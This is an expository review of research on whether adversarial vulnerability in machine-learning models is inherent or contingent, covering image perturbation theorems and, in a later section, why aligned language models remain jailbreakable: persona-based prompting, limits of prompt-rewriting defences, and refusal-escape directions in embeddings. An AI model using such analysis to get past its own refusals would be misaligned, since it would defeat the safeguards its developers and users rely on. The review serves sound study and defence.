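# What evidence could show whether adversarial vulnerability is inherent or contingent

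## What "inherent" and "contingent" vulnerability mean

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would not. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) coined the term after finding that changes too small to see could make image classifiers mislabel a picture. The general problem is older, and *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) traces it to spam filtering, where spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through.

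Researchers disagree about why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The vulnerability is inherent if no classifier could avoid it, or if no classifier learned with feasible data and computation could. It is contingent if it comes from a particular architecture, dataset or training method that another could replace. "Inherent" covers at least three separate claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

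### A photograph and a word problem

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with a photograph from the ImageNet collection. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved each value by 0.007 in that direction. That step matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, so the altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet gave it a different label. They argued that when a model adds up weighted pixel values, each small change shifts the sum slightly, and the total shift grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes much.

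For language models, the change is usually a piece of text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an example from 2023 in which a model was asked how old Jessica is now, given that she is six years older than Claire and Claire will be 20 in two years. The model correctly answered 24. When the experimenters inserted a sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, the model got the question wrong, although the answer was still 24.

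That model is long out of date, and its mistake is not evidence about current models, but the method is still in use. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses irrelevant clauses that Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote for school maths problems. The experimenters checked a random subset by hand to confirm that the right answer stayed the same. They also built a control version with filler text of the same length with the same digits, so any loss of accuracy beyond the control's must come from how the tested model interprets the clause.

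### What a test has to fix

An attacker with unlimited freedom could replace an image altogether, so every claim about robustness needs a threat model, which states which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows. For images, the size limit is normally a number called the perturbation budget, ε, measured in some norm. Two common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) distinguish what the attacker can access (the classifier, the true labels, the distribution of the data), the form of that access (a full description, or only queries), and how much computation the attacker can use. Their own definitions assume full access and depend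 only on whether a harmful change exists, even if finding it is infeasible.

Threat models for language models often don't use a norm to limit the attacker. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the attacker can write anything inside one marked passage, which the model is told to ignore, and a maths problem follows. The attacker wins if, for instance, the model answers 42 or gives the correct answer plus one. A theorem about pixel budgets doesn't apply here. Even for images, a limit on the norm covers only some possible attackers, as *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out.

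For a given threat model, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A better attack within the same budget can only lower this figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate.

The best-known way of raising it is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked versions of its training inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack with a budget of 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) made a network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits. After adversarial training, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Changing the training method, on the same data, therefore removed most of the failures that this attack could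 cause. This is only limited evidence for contingency, because the test used the same simple attack as the training. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that adaptive attacks quickly broke most heuristic defences.

### Four explanations for the same failures

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classification algorithms are vulnerable:

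1. There is no robust classifier to find.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but the computation is intractable.
4. A workable algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

Vulnerability is contingent only if the explanation is a missing algorithm. Under the other explanations it is inherent, in a sense that depends on whether the obstacle is the task itself, the supply of data or the amount of computation required. Each explanation assumes that the obstacles listed above it are absent, so ruling out one doesn't establish any other in particular.

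Impossibility theorems for certain idealised distributions support the claim that no robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues cite human beings as evidence against it, because people classify images with few errors and aren't fooled by the perturbations that fool networks. This evidence is decent but partly circular. If the correct label means whatever a person would say, people are robust by definition, and Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, do interpret the true labelling as human judgement. People also aren't perfectly robust. Diochnos and colleagues mention an experiment with images that could fool people who had limited time to decide. The human example still shows that some process in the world computes a labelling that ignores changes too small to see, but it gives little evidence about whether a network could learn that labelling from a realistic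 training set.

The pessimistic case about data comes from Schmidt and colleagues, who studied two well-separated clouds of points in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier there, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows at least like √d. Bubeck and colleagues reply that √d is not prohibitive. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, and the set of situations the learner might face is not too large, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. For the clouds, where there are about 2^d possibilities, this is roughly d examples. Their learner picks the candidate with the lowest worst-case error on the sample, which may take exponential time. The proof therefore weakens the claim about data, but it ignores computation and assumes that a robust classifier exists.

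Bubeck and colleagues then show that computation can be the obstacle. They construct a task on which a simple linear rule is accurate and easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information for a robust classifier. But learning that classifier takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm in the "statistical query" model, which uses only averages over the data, never individual examples. The model covers logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. It excludes methods such as nearest neighbour, for which the paper offers only a conjecture. Because they built the task for this purpose, their theorem shows that computational hardness can cause vulnerability, but not that it does so for photographs.

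The fourth explanation is that a suitable algorithm exists but nobody has found it. Bubeck and colleagues interpret the whole literature on defences as a search for this algorithm. In 2018, the best surviving defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, stayed below 50% accuracy under changes of about 0.01 per pixel value, when accuracy on unaltered images exceeded 95%. Repeated failures like this fit all four explanations equally well. A success would be much more informative, because training a robust classifier would rule out all three obstacles for that task and threat model.

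### When two inputs are too close

No classifier can be robust at both of two inputs x and x′ that belong to different classes and lie at most 2ε apart. The midpoint z = (x + x′)/2 is within ε of each, since ‖z − x‖ = ‖x − x′‖/2 ≤ ε. With a budget of 0.05, for example, an attacker can push an input of 0.40 up to 0.45 and an input of 0.50 down to the same 0.45. The classifier has to give z a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two starting points. More data or a better algorithm would make no difference. If all inputs pair off in this way, with both members of each pair equally likely, no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. The highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given distribution and threat model is the robustness ceiling, which some papers call intrinsic robustness.

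Close pairs also put robustness in conflict with ordinary accuracy. The Bayes-optimal classifier has the highest possible ordinary accuracy on a known distribution. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives an example in which this classifier labels two nearby points differently. The attacker can always move to a spot with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is the largest possible. A classifier that gives the whole neighbourhood one label is right about one of the points whatever the attacker does.

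If every pair of inputs from opposite classes lies more than 2ε apart, a robust labelling exists. One such labelling gives each point in the space the class of its nearest input. An attacker who starts at an input x and moves by at most ε is still within ε of x and more than ε from every input of the other class, so the label stays the same. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves a version of this for any number of classes, using functions whose output cannot change abruptly near the data. Networks can represent such labellings too. Petersen and Zech prove that for any finite training set with consistent labels, some network of a standard type classifies every training point correctly and has no adversarial example within half the smallest distance between opposite classes. The midpoint argument rules out such a guarantee for any larger distance.

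But that network's width grows in proportion to the number of training points, and the guarantee covers only those points, so the network is in effect memorising them. A learner that must handle new inputs can miss the robust labelling even where it would be easy to find in principle. Petersen and Zech give an example in which all the data lie along one straight line through a high-dimensional space, and the true boundary crosses the line at a right angle. A boundary tilted until it runs almost alongside the line still classifies every data point correctly, so the problem doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy, but a very small step off the line now takes a point across the boundary. This vulnerability is contingent because tilting the boundary back removes it.

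Finding the robust boundary can still require many examples. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes two classes in a plane where any line between them is perfectly accurate but only one is robust at the full margin. To learn that line, the algorithm must see examples close to the boundary. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) notes that when the classes are exactly twice the perturbation budget apart, a finite sample may not be enough to find the exact robust boundary. Measuring the gap between classes in a real dataset therefore helps show whether a robust classifier exists, but gives little evidence about whether anyone can learn it.

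### Wrong compared with what?

The midpoint argument relied on a choice that is easy to miss. It counted the classifier as wrong about z whenever its answer differed from the label of the input the attacker started with. One could instead compare the answer with the true label of z itself. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, x for the original input and z for the changed one. Under the original-label definition the attacker succeeds if h(z) ≠ c(x). Under the true-label definition success means h(z) ≠ c(z). (Some papers use a third test, whether the prediction changed at all, which agrees with the original-label one wherever the classifier was right to begin with.)

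The definitions agree as long as no change within the budget alters the true label, which is a reasonable assumption for a photograph and a budget of 0.007. But if an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" has failed under the first definition and succeeded under the second.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis, describes attacking a fact-checking model by adding trigger words to a claim. The strongest attack lowered the model's score to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 8 of the 18 top triggers were words like "nothing" and "nobody", which reverse the claim's meaning, so the model may have been right in many of the cases counted as failures. The attacks were weaker when the search for triggers also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

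In the extreme case, given by Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label of a string of bits is whether the number of 1s in certain chosen positions is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the true label. A classifier that computes this rule perfectly has an adversarial error of 100% under the original-label definition if the adversary can flip a single bit, and zero under the true-label definition.

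The original-label definition can also make a bad classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits and the learned rule lists those 10 plus 90 extra ones. On random strings, an attacker must change about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's output, so it looks very robust. But changing about 5 bits is enough to make the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no".

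This favours the true-label definition for theory, and both Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos and colleagues adopt it. Experimenters can seldom use it because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, nobody has labels for the changed inputs. They instead compare the model's prediction with the original label and keep the changes small enough that the content presumably stays the same. Bubeck and colleagues, for example, use both definitions in one paper, introducing robust learning with the true label of the changed input and then stating their formal definitions with the original class.

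The choice of definition affects whether it can be true that no robust classifier exists. The midpoint argument can prove this claim under the original-label definition, but the claim is false under the true-label definition, because the true labelling never disagrees with itself and so always has zero adversarial error. A learner can still fail to find that labelling. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine data in which the first two bits always agree and the true label is either the first bit or the second, so no sample, however large, reveals which bit is the label. A learner can have perfect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the two candidate rules disagree. Averaged over the two possible truths, every learner therefore has an adversarial error of at least one half.

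Theorists who use the true-label definition therefore exclude perfect classifiers when proving limits. Mahloujifar and colleagues define intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness any classifier can achieve if its ordinary error is at least some fixed amount, such as 1%. On that reading, vulnerability is inherent when, for any classifier that makes even a few mistakes, the changes allowed to the attacker are enough to turn most inputs into ones the classifier gets wrong.

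## What the impossibility theorems prove

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per label, and an attacker succeeds by moving an input across a boundary. Proving that no robust classifier exists requires showing that most inputs lie close to a boundary wherever the classifier draws it. This is often true in high dimensions, because nearly every point can lie within a short distance of any set that fills half the space. Whether it is true of real data depends on how the data are distributed, and the theorems differ mainly in their assumptions about that distribution.

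### The argument on a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, start with data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The ε-expansion of a set contains every point within distance ε of some member of the set. Their proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality, a result about how small such an expansion can be. Of all the sets that cover at least half the sphere, a half-sphere has the smallest expansion, and even that covers at least

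1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. On an ordinary sphere (n = 3), expanding a half-sphere by 0.05 adds only a narrow band beyond the equator and raises its share from 50% to about 52.5%. With n = 3,072, the same expansion covers more than 98%, because almost all of the surface lies very near the equator.

The rest of the proof takes four steps:

1. Pick a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. One always exists if there are two or more classes.
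2. The points with any other label fill at least half of the sphere. Expand that set by ε.
3. If an input of the chosen class falls in the expanded set, the classifier either gets it wrong already or gives a different label to some point within ε. Only inputs outside the expanded set are safe.
4. The inequality limits the area of the safe region. The class may be denser there than elsewhere, but never denser than its peak, so the share of safe inputs is at most that area multiplied by the peak density.

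The result does not depend on the classifier's architecture or training, so where it applies, it covers every classifier. It uses the original-label definition of an attack, so changes that alter the true class also count as attacks.

### The bound for small colour images

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images fill a cube and not the surface of a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues derive a bound for the cube from a similar inequality for Gaussian (bell-curve) data. Replacing each Gaussian coordinate with its percentile turns the Gaussian cloud into an even spread over the cube, and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5. Points that were close together end up closer, so the inequality carries over. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the share of the chosen class that the classifier gets wrong or an attacker can flip is at least

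1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the peak density of the class. A class that fills the whole cube evenly has U = 1, and a class confined to a small part of the cube has a large U.

The printed exponent is wrong and should be −πε². The paper's appendix simplifies the result with a formula for the tail of the bell curve that lacks a factor of ½, although a later theorem in the same paper has the right exponent. The correction weakens the guarantee. CIFAR-10 photographs have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.009, which is close to the step that fooled GoogLeNet. For images of this size the two versions give:

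| | Formula as printed | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Share misclassified or attackable at ε = 0.5 when U = 1 | at least 93% | at least 85% |
| U beyond which there is no guarantee at ε = 0.5 | about 15 | about 7 |
| ε at which a guarantee begins when U = 2^3072 | about 18 | about 26 |

Two classes with U = 1 would have the same distribution, so no classifier could tell them apart, even without an attacker. A typical member of either would look like static. In the most spread-out case that a classifier could solve, each of two classes fills half of the cube, so U = 2. Even then, the corrected bound guarantees that at least 71% of a class is misclassified or attackable.

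Suppose that every pixel value of a class lies between 0 and 0.5, spread evenly over that range. The class fills (1/2)^3072 of the cube, so U = 2^3072, and the corrected bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. At ε = 16, an attacker can already replace a typical image of this class with a plain grey rectangle, so the theorem is informative only about attackers who could erase the picture. Shafahi and colleagues also give a condition for the weaker guarantee that at least one input in a class is attackable, but for this class it also requires ε to be about 26. A class of photographs probably fills a far smaller fraction of the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether such images are safe.

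A sharper version of the bound accounts for the number of classes. With ten classes, at least one occupies no more than a tenth of the cube. For that class, the guarantee at ε = 0.5 holds until U reaches about 180, which is still far below 2^3072. At U = 2^3072, the guarantee begins at ε of about 25.5 instead of 26.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. If the attacker may change at most k values by any amount, the guaranteed share is 1 − 2U · exp(−k²/n). When U = 1, changing 96 of the 3,072 values is enough to reach 90% of the class. When U = 2^3072, the guaranteed share is above zero only if the attacker can change at least about 2,558 values. The formula for the ℓ∞ norm is the same as for ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ budget of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other, so the guarantee is weak at every budget of interest. Shafahi and colleagues argue that this weakness doesn't come from their proof,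 since some sets have ℓ∞ expansions almost as small as the bound allows. For instance, a classifier that checks only whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5 can be attacked only on images where that pixel is within ε of 0.5.

Shafahi and colleagues prove that having more pixels need not by itself make images more vulnerable. They enlarge every image in a dataset by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. If every classifier of the original images is attackable on a share p of a class with an ℓ2 budget of ε, then every classifier of the enlarged images is attackable on at least the same share with a budget of bε, and the reverse is also true. To prove this, they turn a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by enlarging the image, or averaging each block, before classifying it. Enlarging an image also multiplies its ℓ2 length by b, so the attacker's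 budget stays the same relative to that length.

### Ways out of the bound

Photographs may occupy a low-dimensional surface inside the cube, like a sheet of paper in a room. Such a surface has no volume, so U is infinite and the bound rules nothing out. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding random noise to each pixel gives the data some volume, so the theorem can be applied to the noisy data. U is then finite but may still be very large, since noise of up to 0.05 in either direction guarantees only that U is at most 10^3072. The theorem is therefore relevant in principle, but its bound may be too weak to be useful.

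A classifier could also abstain on some inputs. The proof requires a label for every point in the cube, and a classifier that abstains on most of the cube can leave wide gaps between its labelled regions. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can still push inputs into these gaps, so the classifier exchanges wrong answers for refusals. This helps a system that can fall back on a human, but it helps a spam filter much less, because the filter must either deliver a message or not. Shafahi and colleagues also suggest compressing images before classifying them, which could increase robustness if it doesn't raise U much or discard information that the classifier needs.

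Finally, an adversarial example may exist but take too long to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that for product distributions, in which each coordinate is independent of the others, an attacker can find adversarial examples in polynomial time as long as the classifier's error rate is not negligible. Pixels in photographs are not independent, so the result doesn't directly apply to photographs.

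### Other assumptions about the data

Shafahi and colleagues prove that no classifier can be robust when the data are spread out enough. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues study a task that does have a robust classifier in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their inputs are distributed evenly over two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the label is which sphere the input is on. A classifier that checks whether the distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than 0.15.

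Under their theorem, if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is about 0.10, although two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.4 apart. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. These errors are on the sphere itself, so the attacker never changes the true label. The proof assumes that the data is evenly spread and that the error rate is above zero. An error rate of zero is hard to confirm by testing, since a sample without errors shows only that errors are rare.

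*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes concentration of measure rather than a particular shape for the data. Concentration of measure means that almost every point lies close to any set of non-negligible probability. If a classifier gets a non-negligible share of inputs wrong, almost every input therefore lies close to an error. The assumption fails if the data form well-separated clumps. For example, if half of the inputs are scans of one printed form and half are scans of a very different one, all the errors could be on the first form. An attacker limited to small changes then couldn't cause errors on scans of the second.

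Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generative model produces the data. Such a model turns a list of random Gaussian numbers into an image, and a small change in the numbers causes only a small change in the image. The Gaussian inequality behind the cube bound implies that if a classifier splits the Gaussian space evenly between two labels, a step of length 2 is enough to reach the other label from more than 95% of the points with one label. This step is fairly short, since the typical distance from the centre is about 10 with 100 random numbers. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the step changes the image by at most 2L. The smoothness assumption fails where there is a gap between classes. For example, no series of equally plausible images leads from the letter A to the letter B in a single typeface.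 A generator for both letters would need an abrupt jump somewhere, which makes L very large and the limit on robustness useless.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes a different claim, that a classifier may have to give up ordinary accuracy to become robust. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a result about Gaussian data. A small example shows how this conflict can happen. Suppose an input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 900 weak features, each with an average of +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the label and a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy, because the noise mostly cancels. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift all the averages to the opposite sign, which reduces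 accuracy to about 0.1%. The attacker can't turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the assumption that the strong feature is imperfect. If that feature always matched the label, one classifier would be both perfectly accurate and robust. A real dataset would violate the assumption if features too large for the attacker to alter were enough to identify every object. People arguably rely on such features to recognise photographs, but that doesn't prove that a network can learn them from pixels.

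### Data that permit a robust classifier

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) uses the same geometry to derive what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. The inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the attacker can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then at least one class must have at least a 1 − δ share of its inputs in a set of volume at most C · exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

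Safe inputs must lie at least ε inside their region, and trimming a thin layer off a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. When a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions shrinks by 0.01 in radius, it keeps only 0.99^3072 of its volume, about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A classifier can therefore be robust only if most of a class lies inside a tiny core of its region. If the classes are equally common, the same must hold for every class, with a somewhat larger allowance for error.

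Pal and colleagues use this result to reconcile the impossibility theorems with human vision. If people classify photographs robustly, then photographs must be concentrated, and the theorems for spread-out data don't apply to them. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on how strong the evidence is that people are robust. The theorem also becomes weak when C is large. For example, in a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust, but its existence implies little about how the images are distributed.

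Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k needs a set S_k that contains at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, after removing any overlaps. When δ and γ are both zero, this is essentially the earlier argument about classes more than 2ε apart, but the new version also allows some overlap and applies to whole distributions.

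The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues places no useful limit on robustness in the following example. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P on the sphere, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, which makes the theorem's bound empty. A flat cut that meets the sphere at a distance of 0.1 from P separates the classes. An attacker who can move points by up to 0.01 can change the classification of only the outermost tenth of class 1. Almost none of class 2 is affected, because the ring just outside the cut is a negligible part of a high-dimensional sphere. A classifier can therefore resist most such attacks even when one of the classes is as spread out as possible.

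Another example shows that the data need not be low-dimensional in the usual sense. Two classes fill thin slabs in a cube with sides of length 2. One slab is thin along the first coordinate and the other along the second, and each spans the cube in every other direction. The slabs cross, but a random point in one is rarely near the other. The robust error is at most 2ε plus a term that shrinks with the thickness of the slabs, so for very thin slabs and ε = 0.01 it is at most about 2%.

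These proofs show that a robust classifier exists for certain data, but they don't provide a general way to find it. Pal and colleagues note that their results are compatible with theorems about computational hardness. Of the four explanations for vulnerability, strong concentration rules out only the claim that no robust classifier exists. If the data violated the condition, the classes would overlap within the attacker's budget, as in medical scans where healthy and diseased tissue differ by less than the scanner's noise.

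### Language models

The corresponding results for language models rest on different assumptions, because the attacker can write any prompt. Developers train, or "align", these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) score each possible answer for how well-behaved it is, and measure a model's behaviour on a prompt by the average score of its answers. They prove that, within this framework, if a model has any chance above zero of showing some behaviour, some prompts will trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore does not make a model safe against attackers.

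A simple calculation illustrates why a prompt's length could matter. Suppose a model imitates a mixture of writers, of whom one in a million is malicious, and suppose the malicious writer is twice as likely as the others to produce each sentence of a prompt. After 20 sentences, the odds that the writer is malicious have grown by a factor of 2^20, slightly more than a million, so a malicious continuation is about as likely as a harmless one. Wolf and colleagues regard jailbreaks that make ChatGPT play a malicious character as a demonstration of their result.

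The proof assumes that the model gives the unwanted output a probability above zero. Standard language models meet this condition because they assign at least a tiny probability to every possible string of text. Avoiding it would require making the output impossible, for example with a filter that deletes certain strings before the user sees them. A strict limit on prompt length would also weaken the conclusion, since the theorem guarantees success only for long enough prompts. The theorem shows that attackers without such limits can defeat partial suppression, but not how much effort the attack would take.

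The "defense trilemma" of Bhatt and colleagues concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt x is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper D can satisfy three conditions at once:

- D is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
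- D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

The proof also assumes that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. For example, if prompts are numbers between 0 and 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it also leaves 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold.

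This failure can be very small. A wrapper that leaves x unchanged up to 0.5 and replaces it with 1 − x above 0.5 is continuous, preserves all safe prompts, and fails at only one prompt, whose score is exactly at the threshold. A stronger theorem in the paper proves that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold, but it requires the harmfulness score to rise much faster across the boundary than it changes along the route by which the wrapper moves prompts. This condition fails if the wrapper moves prompts in the direction in which the score falls fastest.

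The proof assumes that a defence is continuous and that the space of prompts is connected. Real defences routinely violate the first assumption, since a filter that refuses some requests and passes others changes abruptly at its boundary. Real prompts violate the second because they are strings of separate tokens. Bhatt and colleagues respond with a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a wrapper that makes everything safe must give two different prompts the same rewrite. As they acknowledge, any filter that replaces a harmful request with a harmless one does this on purpose, so the finite version hardly limits safety. They also list training-time alignment, output filters and human review as defences that the theorems don't cover.

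They mapped responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a grid that classified prompts by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. In a simulation on this map, a defence that could make prompts jump up to eight cells left no unsafe cells. A smooth defence left 68 cells unsafe on a smoothed version of the map, including all three that the stronger theorem had predicted. But the experimenters had designed this defence to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction of improvement, so its failure confirms the mathematics without showing much about defences that people would want to use. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, had no responses above the unsafe threshold of 0.5, so the theorems didn't apply to it. With the threshold at 0.3, half of the 14 cells with data were unsafe. Whether a system satisfies the premises can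 therefore depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) studies a language model's internal computations. It represents a prompt by its embedding, the array of numbers into which the model converts text, and lets the attacker vary these numbers continuously. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to these numbers that moves the model from refusing towards answering, while the model still interprets the request as harmful. The paper's theorem is about what a model loses if all such directions are removed.

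The argument assumes that the relevant computations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function's values on any small open region determine its values throughout the connected domain containing that region. Removing every escape direction near harmful prompts fixes how the model's shared components must behave there, and analyticity extends that requirement to harmless prompts. If helpful answers to harmless prompts require different behavior from those components, the model can't meet both requirements exactly.

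The theorem depends on escape directions being removed exactly, because an analytic function that is zero on an interval must be zero everywhere, while one that is only close to zero there can be large elsewhere. The function x^10, for example, stays below 0.00001 for all x between 0 and 0.3 and still reaches 1 at x = 1. Chen and colleagues concede that reducing escape directions below some useful level may be enough in practice. They also don't prove that the requirements for harmful and harmless prompts conflict in every real model. A model could also violate the analyticity assumption by using hard switches. Some models send different inputs to different sub-networks, and the theorem applies only within a region where this routing stays the same. If harmful and harmless requests took different routes, removing the escape directions on one route would imply nothing about the other.

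Chen and colleagues looked for escape directions in five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of model and attack method. Escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local shift from refusing to answering. This is weaker support than it sounds because the researchers represented a prompt's harmful meaning by a single direction, so a change in almost any other direction could count as an escape. They left comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewrites to future work, and without these it's unclear whether the measured directions explain why a jailbreak succeeds.

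## Whether the pessimistic claims could be tested as written

Theorems state their assumptions exactly. But researchers, companies and governments also make the pessimistic case in ordinary sentences, and an experiment can count against a sentence only if the wording settles beforehand which result would do so. A claim that meets this standard is scoreable. It has to specify:

- the models it covers, which could be every possible classifier, every network trained in a certain way, or the products on sale in a given year
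- the data on which those models have to work
- the threat model, including the perturbation budget if there is one
- the level of robustness that is supposedly out of reach
- a date, or a limit on the data and computation that a defender may use

"Neural networks will always be fragile" specifies only the models. A single result could refute a more specific claim, such as "No classifier trained on CIFAR-10's own training images will exceed 80% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 before 2030", which also gives the training data, the size of the changes, an accuracy threshold and a deadline. The limit of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, is the usual one for this dataset. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, flags an entry whose developers used 7.9/255 instead.

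The claim also has to specify what counts as a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues called radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, "naturally immune" to adversarial examples because the one they tested had low confidence when it was fooled. Their attack made it misclassify 55.4% of handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. That description holds if only confident mistakes count as failures, but the network's robust accuracy was below 45%.

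### One robust classifier, every possible attack

One robust classifier would refute the claim that every classifier is vulnerable, but a classifier is robust only if it withstands every attack in the threat model. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each by up to eight steps in either direction, which allows up to about 10^3780 altered versions. Nobody can try them all, so a high score may only mean that nobody has found the right attack yet. RobustBench acknowledges that it is often unclear which defences add robustness and which only stop particular attacks, and it invites people to submit better attacks.

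A certified defence avoids this problem, because it comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the output on a given input. Suppose someone claims every classifier fails on at least 90% of CIFAR-10 images under a stated budget. A classifier that is correct on 60% of the test images, with a certificate for each, refutes the claim, and no later attack can change that. The certificates apply only to that budget, so they would not refute a claim about larger changes.

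The optimists' claim that a robust method exists faces the same difficulty. No number of broken defences can refute it, because the next defence might work. Shafahi and colleagues report that one team of attackers broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference, but an optimist can accept all seven failures and still hold the claim. Refuting it outright would take a proof that every classifier fails on the data in question, or a measurement of the robustness ceiling.

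Failures can still make optimism less plausible if the optimist says how likely each attempt was to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the probability of 50 failures in a row would be about 8%, so such a run would be fairly strong evidence against those odds. But the attempts aren't independent, because the same attack tends to break defences that share a weakness. Fifty broken defences may therefore amount to only a few separate trials.

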